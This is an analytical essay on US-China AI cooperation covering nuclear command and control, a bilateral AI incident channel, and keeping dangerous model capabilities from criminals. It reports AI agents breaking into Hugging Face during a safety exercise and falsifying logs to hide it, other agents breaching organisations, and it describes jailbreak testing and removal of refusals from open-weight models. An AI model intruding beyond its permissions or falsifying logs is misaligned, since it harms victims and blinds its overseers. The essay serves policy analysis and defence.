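Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University proposed ways to build on the 2024 understanding in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (2026), published the day before Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May. He wanted the two countries to promote joint statements on its principle at the United Nations and to persuade Britain, France and Russia to adopt it. He also suggested extending the principle to other strategic systems with "high deterrence potential". He did not name any, but proposed that Track II dialogues begin defining the term.

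Sun considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) unrealistic and thinks the two countries should also consider AI's possible benefits there. His most practical suggestion is for experts to break down weapon systems and conflict scenarios into separate steps, identify the risks at each step, and look for red lines both sides could accept.

Applying this method to the false alarm above would mean examining the steps before the president's decision. The two governments might allow AI to flag a possible launch but require confirmation from a second sensor that uses different software. They might also require staff to tell the president which parts of the assessment came from AI. These rules would address the lack of time and information, which a general promise of human control does not. Each government could publish its rules without revealing how its software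 works, but the other would still have to trust that officers followed them.

Sun is cautious about how quickly this could happen, citing secrecy, verification and a lack of trust as obstacles. He advises the two sides to deepen the principles they already share before "rushing into substantive military dialogues". Chan thought Xi might want an official dialogue on military AI anyway, to reduce the risk of miscalculation or unintended escalation. The two positions are compatible if officials begin with definitions and leave weapons programmes for later. Liao told VOA that there were still too few concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or prolong a war. American and Chinese experts could also start by writing such scenarios together, without using secret information.

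### Why the duty is equal

All of these proposals would bind both countries in the same way, which makes sense because the danger comes from giving a machine authority over weapons. A country can do this with a mediocre model as easily as with an excellent one. A faulty warning system in either country would put the other's cities at risk, and a lead of several months in frontier models would not change that.

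The country with better AI may trust it too much, while the country with worse AI may fear being too slow in a war and hand decisions over to AI. Neither risk is a reason for one government to wait for the other to act first, and a joint promise lets them commit at the same time.

Xi said at the White House in September that the United States and China are leading nations in AI and have "both the capability and responsibility" to keep it under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026). Bessent said in an interview that the United States must stay ahead in AI, but that keeping a human involved in major operations had "nothing to do with competition".

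China has refused to negotiate three-way nuclear arms reductions, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian ones, The Korea Times reported. Asia Financial put the totals at about 500 operational Chinese warheads and 1,770 American ones. China's argument does not apply to human control of nuclear weapons, because a government with 500 warheads can put a person in charge of them as readily as one with 1,770.

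Waiting may still be riskier for China than for the United States. A smaller arsenal is easier to destroy in a surprise attack, so a rule that made leaders wait for a second sensor to confirm a warning could worry Chinese planners more than American ones. The two governments could accept the same duty to wait and still disagree about how many minutes it should require.

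## A channel for warning each other about AI incidents

Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 on a channel that either government could use to warn the other about a serious AI incident, or to ask about one, before deciding how to respond. The channel could make it less likely that a president starts a war by mistaking software that a company has lost control of for an enemy attack, which could happen even if humans are in charge of every missile.

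### What the two governments agreed

The published commitment is a single sentence. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House version, which says the two countries "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints it alongside the Chinese government's English text, which makes the same commitment but uses "AI" instead of "SI". Unlike the military understanding of November, the agreement to set up a channel is therefore in writing, and the two governments' wording otherwise matches.

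After meeting He Lifeng on 20 September, Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to Business Standard's *US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026). He wanted the two leading AI powers to move "from opaque to more transparency". The Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix reported in 凤凰网's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026) that by the next day Bessent had told CNBC both sides had agreed to open a hotline or "incident line".

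The published sentence leaves out who would operate the channel, which incidents would call for a warning, what a warning would contain and whether the other government would have to answer. Within days, the Greek technology outlet InfoCom pointed out in *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) that the White House had given no starting date, list of incidents or description of the information to be shared.

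Officials have since hinted at a threshold for alerts but have not defined it. Bessent spoke in November of alerts about "serious incidents", and UDN described a channel for major AI emergencies. AFP interviewed Stephen Wu, an investor, for The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. He asked whether an "incident" would mean a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would handle communications on each side.

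The two governments may also disagree about who decides whether a threat to national security is serious. In 虎嗅网's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), an essay on a Chinese business and technology site, the commentator Wang Zhiyuan wrote that Bessent was leading on the hotline for the United States, while China had not clearly taken on its own end. Wang described the question of who decides as the main dispute, and said China insists on reciprocity so that the United States cannot set the threshold alone. He is not an official source, but his account fits China's public position. According to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the dialogue rested on respect, fairness and reciprocity.

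### The incidents that made the idea urgent

In July 2026, nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, though no person had ordered them to. According to a Reuters report that VOA cited, this happened during a safety exercise, and the agents tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs.

A warning system may be delayed because a company doesn't immediately know that its own AI caused an incident. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. For the nine days between the start of the attack and that finding, neither OpenAI nor the American government could have warned anyone.

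Xiao Qian has written that a Chinese open-weight model helped contain the incident. If so, the case is a small example of practical cooperation, in which a Chinese product was used to respond to a problem caused by an American one. But Xiao is a participant in the debate, and readers can check the claim against Hugging Face's own account of its response.

Australia's government later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. News reports called this the Medicare hack, after the country's public health insurance scheme. In July, Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure that its models had breached three real organisations during tests that staff had set up wrongly.

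None of these breaches caused a crisis between governments, partly because the victims were companies or were in friendly countries. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, asked what would happen if AI agents entered sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure instead. He said it was unclear how either government would assure the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway", AFP reported in The Straits Times.

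Another reported case did involve China. Wang describes a CNN report that an analyst at the American special operations command used an AI chatbot in the spring of 2026 to examine a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and troops had assembled to board the ship before a senior analyst reread the report and rejected it. CNN relied on four sources, the Pentagon declined to comment, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said they did not know about the matter.

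Wang suggests that this story led to the incident channel, because CNN published it on 18 September and the New York talks began two days later. The timing is weak evidence, since neither government has linked the story to the channel and the breaches in July had already given both a reason to want one.

A channel for runaway agents would not have covered the ship incident, because the chatbot did not enter anyone's network. It is also hard to imagine the Pentagon volunteering to Beijing that it had nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a software error. If the troops had boarded, however, an explanation within the hour might have been very valuable.

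### What a working channel would need

Governments can only warn each other about incidents they know of, and companies usually learn of them first. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore thought the channel was easily within reach, but criticized the plan for lacking any role for the private sector (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*).

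The two countries would start from different reporting rules. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to a state office, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Chinese rules from the same year give operators of critical infrastructure one hour to report a serious incident on their own networks. California's duty falls on the developer whose model caused the incident, while China's falls on the organisation that suffered it. A channel needs prompt reports from both developers and affected organisations, since either may notice an incident first. Companies would also have to watch their agents closely, because a legal duty to report would not have helped OpenAI notice its own agents any sooner.

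The governments also need a threshold for reporting, or minor incidents will fill the channel. According to Wang, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, recorded 306 cases of AI loss of control in July 2026, about ten a day. Most would not concern both countries, and many were presumably minor faults, but staff who received even a tenth of them would soon struggle to pick out the important ones.

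Triolo thought a likely trigger for a warning would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. This test is fairly easy to apply, since engineers can usually establish that an agent entered a system without permission, and it allows a warning before anyone is hurt. But it also covers many harmless intrusions. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that he expected the governments to concentrate on incidents that do grave physical or economic damage, such as an AI system accidentally attacking a hospital's computers and forcing the hospital to close. Limiting warnings to such incidents would produce far fewer messages, but it would miss an agent that is inside a power company's network and has not yet done damage.

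Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguished accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. She said that both countries' leaders should hear quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command and control or similarly critical infrastructure. The governments would have most reason to report accidents. A government that had ordered an attack would not announce it, so for deliberate attacks the channel would mainly help when criminals or other non-state actors were responsible. Officials often cannot tell at first which kind of incident they are facing, so they would need to be able to send a warning before they knew the cause.

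Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank with ties to China's Ministry of State Security, has proposed that the two countries agree on shared terms for AI risks and on graded levels of response, instead of one fixed red line. The three American suggestions could then all be used, each marking a different level. The table shows how that might look, using illustrative examples and response times that none of the four experts proposed.

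| Level of danger | Closest American suggestion | Example | Who would talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access without lasting damage | Triolo | An agent enters a university's website and leaves | Technical staff, within a day |
| Serious physical or economic harm | Chan | An agent shuts down a hospital | Technical staff at once, then senior officials |
| Danger to nuclear command or similar systems | Sisson | An agent enters a network that carries missile warnings | The two leaders, as soon as possible |

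The strongest reason to prefer levels is that mistakes do less harm. An official who is unsure can send a low-level notice and raise it later, whereas a single red line would force a choice between saying nothing and declaring a crisis. Levels also make the scheme easier to adjust as models improve, since the governments can move one type of incident up or down without reopening the whole agreement. But they could argue about the level while the incident gets worse. A simple remedy would be to let the government that suffers the harm choose the initial level.

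Triolo expected each country to need dedicated technical staff to receive the messages, either in an existing AI safety institution or in a new regulatory body. They would have to be on duty at all hours, read both languages and be able to reach a company's engineers by phone at night. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua listed similar requirements to Lim and Kok: designated points of contact, a way of classifying incidents and emergency procedures. He thought the channel could work without strategic trust, because it requires only that both sides admit they share vulnerabilities.

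So far, though, the economic officials have led the work. They can settle the terms, but they would be a poor choice to operate the channel because they also negotiate tariffs. If the same people handled both, either government might be tempted to suspend the channel during a trade dispute. Triolo believed that an incident channel could stay useful in tense periods, but that how long it lasted would depend on how well the two sides protected sensitive information.

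The staff at each end would also need practice. In *Before the first AI crisis*, a piece for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote that Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking". The governments could begin by discussing the breaches of 2026, which are already public. Experts told VOA that even a first exchange about recent incidents, safety practices and each side's view of the risks would show that the two governments were serious about keeping the channel open.

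### An American agent in a Chinese hospital

This hypothetical case shows what the message and the reply would have to do. An American company is testing an agent that looks for weaknesses in software. At 2 a.m. Beijing time, the agent strays outside the test and enters the network of a hospital in Wuhan. By 3 a.m., the hospital's laboratory system has failed and ambulances are going to other hospitals. The hospital's engineers trace the traffic to rented servers in Virginia and inform the authorities.

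Chinese officials now have to decide whether the incident was an accident or an American attack. The evidence fits both, since an intelligence agency could rent the same servers. Some officials may want to retaliate with a similar attack before the attackers reach other hospitals.

At 3:30 the Chinese desk sends a message with the time of the intrusion, the addresses the traffic came from and the kind of damage, and asks whether an American AI system could be responsible. This reveals very little. The intruder already has the addresses it used, and the message does not show how Chinese engineers detected the traffic or which other networks they monitor.

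The American desk confirms within minutes that it has received the message and promises a fuller answer by 5:30. It asks the owner of the servers who is renting them, then calls that company, whose engineers find the agent and stop it. At 5:20 the desk replies that a private company's test caused the intrusion, that no government agency ordered it, and that the agent stopped at 5:00. It also lists the accounts the agent used so the hospital can close them. The reply leaves out the model's parameters and the company's test instructions because the Chinese side does not need them.

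The hospital can check part of this immediately. If the traffic did stop at 5:00, the people who wrote the reply were in contact with whoever controlled the agent. But that does not prove the intrusion was an accident, because an intelligence agency could also have switched off its own operation and blamed a company. A channel makes that lie easier to tell, and this is a serious objection to having one. However, the lie would probably work only once or twice, and a government caught telling it would lose its means of explaining a real accident later. Meanwhile, the honest reply has given Chinese leaders a reason to wait, since waiting does little harm once the damage has stopped.

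The American side faces a harder choice if the agent got in through a previously unknown flaw in the hospital's software. The hospital cannot fix the flaw without learning what it is. Explaining it would show China something about what the model can do, and American intelligence agencies might prefer to keep the flaw secret for their own use. A reasonable compromise would be to report it to the software's maker, which could then fix it for every customer, including American hospitals.

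The timetable is also optimistic. If the company needed nine days to recognise its own agent, as OpenAI did, the American desk would have nothing to report at 5:20. It should then say that it does not know and when it will write again. A denial that later proved false would be worse than no answer, because Chinese officials would have good reason to doubt every later message.

If the company notices first and stops the agent before the laboratory fails, Triolo's threshold would still require a warning, but Chan's would not. The company would have strong reasons to keep quiet, such as the risk of a lawsuit, and the hospital might discover the intrusion weeks later with no explanation. This is a good reason to include harmless intrusions at the lowest level, even though they would make up most of the messages.

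### What earlier hotlines can teach

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, when urgent letters between the leaders had taken hours to arrive. The line carried written messages rather than voice calls, and each side wrote in its own language. This reduced the danger of a hasty translation and gave the reader time to think. Operators sent test messages every hour, so both governments knew the line worked and was staffed. The agreement did not oblige either leader to send or answer anything.

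Eight years later, the two governments added duties under the Accidents Agreement of 1971. Each promised to notify the other immediately of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. The government whose weapon was involved also had to try to make it harmless. Each government had to notify the other as well if its missile-warning system detected unidentified objects or signs of interference that could create a risk of war, even if it could not explain them.

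The AI channel of 2026 resembles the 1963 hotline without the 1971 agreement, because the governments have promised a line but have not published any duty to use it. They could copy much of the 1971 agreement, including its requirement that whoever owns the dangerous object stop it. The main difference is that governments owned every nuclear weapon and knew roughly where each one was, while private companies run most AI agents, and copies of an open-weight model can run on computers that neither the developer nor its government knows about.

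The two countries' record shows the limits of a direct line. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which the American government said was an accident. Lim and Kok recalled that US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts afterward. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, Lloyd Austin. The Chinese defence ministry said the United States had not created the proper atmosphere for a conversation.

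American officials usually see a hotline as most useful when relations are worst. The 2023 refusal suggests that Chinese officials may see a call as a courtesy the caller has to earn, or may not want to talk before their own leaders have settled on a position. An AI channel staffed by technicians might avoid some of these problems, because an engineer can confirm an address or a time without speaking for the president. It would also help if the governments agreed in advance that replying is not an admission of fault.

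Military contacts have improved since then, although slowly. Defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026 to discuss crisis communications, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). The two armed forces were also working on a memorandum about preventing accidents, which Beijing revealed after Xi's September visit. The newspaper attributed the slow progress to differing views within the American administration, so Chinese reluctance is not the only obstacle. The two governments should also decide how the military line and the AI channel fit together, because an incident such as a drone malfunction could fall under either, and officers should not have to debate which one to use.

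### Whether most of the warnings would be American

The best-known incidents of 2026 came from OpenAI and Anthropic. If both countries had been equally obliged to report incidents that summer, the American government would probably have sent most of the messages. CICIR has called for American companies to disclose first, but the channel as announced treats the two countries alike.

However, the public record is a poor guide to how often Chinese systems go wrong, because it includes only what people noticed and disclosed. Suppose companies in each country had ten serious incidents a year, but American companies disclosed eight and Chinese companies disclosed one. The record would then include eight times as many American incidents, although the true numbers were equal. Nobody knows the actual rates. American companies may also have more accidents, since they have stronger models and more chips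 to run large tests.

Open-weight models make incidents even harder to count. The developer of a closed model has records when it misbehaves, but if a downloaded copy of a Chinese model attacks a hospital in Ohio, the developer may never hear about it, and the hospital may not learn which model was involved. Bessent told Axios that Chinese officials "didn't realize how powerful their open source models are", according to The News' *U.S. proposes AI emergency alert system with China*. In November he went further, saying that people were using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks, but the Reuters report in The Straits Times gave no examples. He has an interest in making the problem look shared, though he could well be right.

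The wording of the duty would determine how many of these cases came to light. If each government had to report incidents caused by models its companies had built, China would have to report incidents involving copies it could not see. If each had to report only incidents that began on its own territory, neither government would have to report one caused by a Chinese model that criminals ran in a third country. The 1971 agreement suggests a better rule, that a government must warn the other when it learns of a danger to it, whoever built the system. That duty would be the same for both governments and would not require either to provide information it does not have.

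The United States might still send several warnings for each one it received, but a warning also protects the country that sends it. In the hospital case, the American reply removed a reason for China to retaliate against the United States. The main drawback would be for the companies, whose mistakes would become known to a rival government. China could help by promising to keep the warnings confidential, since American companies will look for reasons not to report if they expect their errors to appear in the Chinese press.

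## Keeping dangerous AI capabilities from criminals and terrorists

The incident channel is for use after an AI system has caused trouble, but Bessent's first stated aim for the talks was prevention. In May 2026 he announced a "protocol" whose purpose was "to make sure non-state actors don't get ahold of these models", according to the transcript that Geopolitechs published. The protocol was not among the results announced in September.

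Bessent's wording suits closed models, which criminals have to steal or reach through an account, better than open-weight models, which they can download. A protocol for open-weight models would have to address a model's capabilities and refusals before its developer publishes it. Bessent also said that the American companies' safety work with the government had been entirely voluntary. The American government would therefore need new rules or the companies' consent before it could promise anything on their behalf.

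### Why both governments want to prevent misuse

Criminals and terrorists could attack either country, so each government has its own reason to stop them. Chan argued in his interview with Hass that cooperation here does not require "broad trust, strategic alignment, or compromise on national interests". Fred Teng, who heads the America China Public Affairs Institute, called it "responsible self-protection" in *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026), an article in the state-run China Daily. But Semafor reported that some people in Washington think any such dialogue could backfire, and the former American officials in Kimmel's poll gave talks on this topic no better than an even chance. Even if both governments want the same result, they could still disagree about whose companies should change what they do.

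The evidence is best for cyberattacks, because testers can let a model attack a simulated network and measure how far it gets. In July 2026 the British and American government testing bodies, UK AISI and CAISI, did this with Kimi K3, a model from Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The most capable American models reached step 28.5 on average.

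One success in ten is worrying because a criminal can run many copies of a model at once. If each attempt independently has a 10 percent chance of success, ten attempts on similar networks have about a 65 percent chance of at least one success. The simulation was easier than most real targets, though, because it had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a path deliberately built in for the attacker. UK AISI and CAISI conclude only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks when someone directs it and gives it a way in. Many small hospitals and local governments probably have networks like that.

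The cost of attacks is also falling. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AISI put the cost of one long run of the same exercise at about $85 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was also the weakest of the three, so the cheapest run would not be the best value for every criminal.

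Biological weapons could do far more harm, but the evidence about them is weaker. Evaluators cannot let a novice try to make a dangerous virus, so they rely on substitutes, such as counting how often a model answers sensitive questions. A detailed answer might still be wrong, and someone with a correct one still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill.

Chan expects AI to help with some of those obstacles too, including finding materials and spreading a pathogen. He is especially concerned about biological design tools, AI programs that researchers use to design proteins or to modify viruses that carry genes into cells. Many of these are much smaller than frontier models, so a protocol limited to frontier models would not cover them.

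### What experts from both countries have proposed

Chan set out these concerns in Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a set of four essays by members of the think tank's Track II dialogue with Tsinghua University. Michael O'Hanlon, also of Brookings, and two Chinese participants, Qi Haotian and Zheng Lefeng, replied to him. Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander, two American writers on technology policy, described the essays as "a common understanding of the AI risks from nonstate actors" in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (2026). The essays do broadly agree on the dangers, but they are individual opinions and differ on how much the two countries could achieve.

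Chan's main proposal is shared safety guidelines, including limits on the help a model gives with cyber, chemical and biological attacks. He wants to prevent "safety arbitrage", in which criminals turn to a more permissive model when one refuses to help them. If American models refused to help build a weapon and one capable Chinese model agreed, the American refusals would achieve little. The same is true with the countries reversed, so each government's rules are more effective if the other has similar ones.

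Developers would need to test these safeguards before release. MacCarthy and Schonander suggested in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) that the two governments compare testing methods. Each country would adopt good practices for its own reasons and tell the other about them, rather than negotiate a deal in which one side tests its models only if the other does. This avoids arguments over who goes first, but neither government would have grounds to object if the other did very little.

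Cooperation against crime would mean sharing what companies and police learn about attempted misuse. A group might test its methods on an American model and then carry out the attack with a Chinese one, and without sharing, neither country's police would see the whole plan. Chan's list of what to share includes example prompts, patterns of behaviour and suspected groups. He notes that the two countries have already cooperated to a limited degree on terrorism, cybercrime and drugs.

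Xiao and Qi would both give priority to some kinds of infrastructure. Qi names core financial systems, government information systems and health care networks. Teng wants the governments to share information on threats to hospitals and power grids. Criminals would ignore a list of protected sites, so its value would depend on what the governments did with it. Each government could promise, for example, to act quickly against anyone on its territory who attacks a listed site in the other country.

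O'Hanlon supports screening the people who want to use advanced tools for making genetic material. A laboratory that needs a stretch of DNA often orders it from a specialised company, which can check whether the customer is a genuine researcher and compare the order with a list of dangerous sequences. Unlike safeguards in an AI model, these checks work no matter which model helped the customer, or whether any did. But a sequence designed with AI may not resemble anything on the list, and a customer rejected by one company can try another. Both governments would therefore have to make screening compulsory for all their suppliers, including those that sell machines for making DNA in the buyer's own laboratory.

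Still, O'Hanlon doubts that such measures would be enough. Biological laboratories and computers are much harder to find and inspect than nuclear plants, and governments have never agreed on how to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. He thinks controls will work only if the major powers act with shared purpose. He sees the dispute between China and Taiwan as the main obstacle, and his essay ends by urging them to find a way to coexist.

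Zheng argues that an agreement between only the United States and China would leave criminals free to use the least regulated system from any other country, and wants it extended through the United Nations. Zheng is right in the long run. For now, though, the two countries build most of the leading models, so an agreement between them would cover most of what a criminal would want to use.

### What changes when a developer publishes the weights

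Developers train a model to refuse certain requests, a safeguard that stays with the model wherever it runs. Other safeguards belong to the service around the model, such as filters that block dangerous answers, staff who look for suspicious use, and the power to close an account. A company that publishes a model's weights gives these up for every copy that someone else runs.

The refusal training is also easy to undo. A user with the weights can train the model further until it stops refusing, or find and suppress the part of it that produces refusals. AISI therefore describes the risk from publishing a highly capable cyber model as "persistent and irreversible". A developer that finds a serious flaw a week later can publish a safer version but cannot make anyone switch to it.

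Publishing the weights therefore weakens some of the proposed measures much more than others.

| Measure | Who would have to act | Effect once a capable model is public |
|---|---|---|
| Testing safeguards before release | AI developers and government testers | Can inform the decision to publish, but users can remove the safeguards later |
| Sharing information on misuse | AI companies and police | Companies cannot see what private copies do |
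| Protecting listed infrastructure | Governments and operators | Still works |
| Screening genetic orders | Companies that make or sell the means to make DNA | Still works |

The last two measures would require about the same of both countries. The first would require more of Chinese developers, because their best models are mostly open-weight. An American company can release a closed model with imperfect safeguards and fix them as it learns how people misuse the model. A Chinese company planning to publish a model's weights would have to get the safeguards right beforehand, keep the most dangerous abilities out of the model, or not publish.

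A delay could help even if publication is eventually unavoidable. AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before criminals have similar tools. The lag was six to ten months for most of 2025 and has since fallen to four to seven months.

Chinese defenders benefit less from the time gained by withholding a model. When Anthropic withheld Mythos, it set up Project Glasswing to let selected organisations use the model to protect their systems. MacCarthy and Schonander report that the project grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, and that Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. A Chinese developer asked to hold back a model while defenders prepare could reasonably object that those defenders do not include Chinese hospitals and banks.

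### How Chinese and American safeguards compare

MacCarthy and Schonander wrote in their May article that Chinese open models are riskier than American ones. They cited an evaluation which found that Kimi K2.5, an earlier Moonshot model, refused requests to make biological weapons less reliably than American models did. They gave no figures and did not describe the test, so their article does not show how large the difference is.

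Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and the American government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), completed its evaluation on 8 July. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the testers downloaded the model and ran it on their own servers. They gave it 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, such as requests for help with sabotage. They then repeated the test with jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. For each model, they used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks.

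GLM-5.2 refused most of the malicious requests, even with a jailbreak, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused when the testers gave it ten longer tasks that required developing an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a security flaw. The testers did not mention any criminal purpose in these tasks. Security researchers might make the same requests, so a model that always refused them would be useless for much legitimate work, but a criminal can also make them without stating the purpose.

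GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions much more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models tested. CAISI measured only whether the models answered and how fully, not accuracy, so the result does not show how useful the answers would be.

The set-up favoured the American models in one respect. CAISI tested them as the public uses them, with the companies' filters on. It tested GLM-5.2 from the downloaded weights, without any filters that Z.ai may apply on its own service, and acknowledged that results on that service might differ. This is the right comparison for judging what a criminal could obtain, since a criminal would also download the weights, but it is less fair for judging how careful the two countries' developers are.

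In another respect, the test probably understated the danger from GLM-5.2. CAISI did not test a version with its refusals removed, which is what a serious criminal would use, so its figures are a lower bound on how much the model can be made to help.

CAISI belongs to one of the two governments in the dispute, but Britain's AISI, which belongs to neither, found much the same. It reported that safeguards hardly interfered with its tests of recent open-weight models. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task but usually complied when the testers asked again. In the joint evaluation, Kimi K3's safeguards also did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or attack the simulated network.

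This evidence suggests that the leading Chinese models have weaker safeguards, although it covers only a few of them. Part of the problem has little to do with publishing weights. Z.ai could train its next model to refuse more questions about biology, which would shrink the gap that CAISI measured. But no known training method makes refusals permanent in a model whose weights are public, whether it is American or Chinese. An agreement could therefore call for Chinese companies to match American refusal rates fairly soon, while preventing the removal of safeguards remains a research problem for both countries.

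The Kimi K3 evaluation also showed that testing a model before its weights are published is practical. Moonshot offered the model as a service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The two institutes released their first results on 23 July, four days before that deadline. That is very little time to act on a bad result, but a developer could easily allow more.

### The case for open weights

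Open-weight models let people use AI without sending their data to a foreign company, and they help independent researchers. AISI relies on them for some of its safety work. CAISI could examine GLM-5.2 without Chinese permission, whereas no Chinese laboratory can do the same with Mythos. If both countries promised to train their models to refuse certain requests, the American government could check many Chinese models more easily than the Chinese government could check the American ones.

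The attack on Hugging Face illustrates what defenders can lose when only closed models are available, since safety restrictions that hinder criminals can also hinder their victims. Hall reports in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* that the company first tried to investigate with commercial American models, but their safety restrictions blocked them from analysing some of the malicious code. The company then used a Chinese open-weight model. This supports Xiao's claim that such a model helped, at least with the investigation.

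American businesses use these models too. Hall cites a Mozilla report finding that seven of the ten most-used models in August on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese and open-weight. In July, dozens of startups urged the Trump administration to think carefully before banning or strictly limiting foreign models, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*.

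American policy also makes it hard to ask China to stop publishing open models. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration encouraged American companies to release such models and said they have "geostrategic value". MacCarthy and Schonander point out that the United States places no restrictions on its own open models. They believe China would see American pressure as an attempt to hold back its AI industry in the name of safety. The same rule against publishing models above a certain level of danger could bind both countries, but the American government would first have to agree to apply it to OpenAI and Meta.

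Criminals have misused closed models too. Anthropic disclosed in August 2025 that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and demand payment. But the company was able to detect the misuse and ban the accounts, which it could not have done if the criminal had been running a downloaded copy of the model.

Other critics think the debate focuses too much on the model. Hanna Foerster, a computer science researcher at Cambridge, told Hall that much of the danger comes from the surrounding software that lets a model read files, run programs and act on its own. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face wants safety checks to cover an agent's permissions. A chatbot that can only talk is less dangerous than an agent with network access, but criminals can build the surrounding software themselves, so rules about it would mostly restrain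 careful users.

Ion Stoica of the University of California, Berkeley, doubts that restrictions on American developers would stop criminals, since comparable models would be available elsewhere. This is a strong argument against one country acting alone, but a weaker one against a joint rule, because the developers of the best alternatives would face the same limits. He also worries about leaving the most powerful systems to a few companies, and a joint rule would make that problem worse.

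### Copied abilities and the question of who is answerable

Some American officials argue that Chinese developers are publishing abilities they took from American models through distillation. Distillation trains a model on a stronger model's answers, without needing access to its weights. Companies also routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions.

OpenAI and Anthropic said early in 2026 that Chinese companies were distilling their models on a large scale. In April the White House made a similar accusation in a memo by Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser. He added that distillation can strip out the guardrails that keep a model's answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Those guardrails have little to do with biological weapons, but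 distillation can also strip out refusals, since a developer that copies a model's programming skill does not automatically copy its reluctance to use that skill for harm.

In July, Kratsios said that Moonshot had developed Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and Bessent threatened sanctions. DW (2026) reported that Moonshot denied this and credited original improvements to the model's design. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, about five weeks before Kimi K3 came out, and withdrew it for part of that time. Moonshot could have used Fable 5 late in training, but distillation over so short a period is unlikely to explain most of what Kimi K3 can do.

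The most detailed accusation came on 8 September, in a joint advisory from the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. It named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to MeriTalk's summary, the advisory said these companies had extracted billions of tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) across millions of interactions since at least late 2024. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of this. They also accused the companies of switching between several routes to gain unauthorised access and of sharing bulk-bought subscriptions among teams of developers, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

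The US agencies accept in their advisory that distillation can be legitimate, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*. The American complaint is about scale and deception. Anthropic has described fake accounts and stolen payment cards, according to Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*. Just Security bases the case for government action on a different concern, that the copied abilities could reach China's armed forces and intelligence services. That danger may be serious, but it involves a state, so a protocol on criminals and terrorists would not address it.

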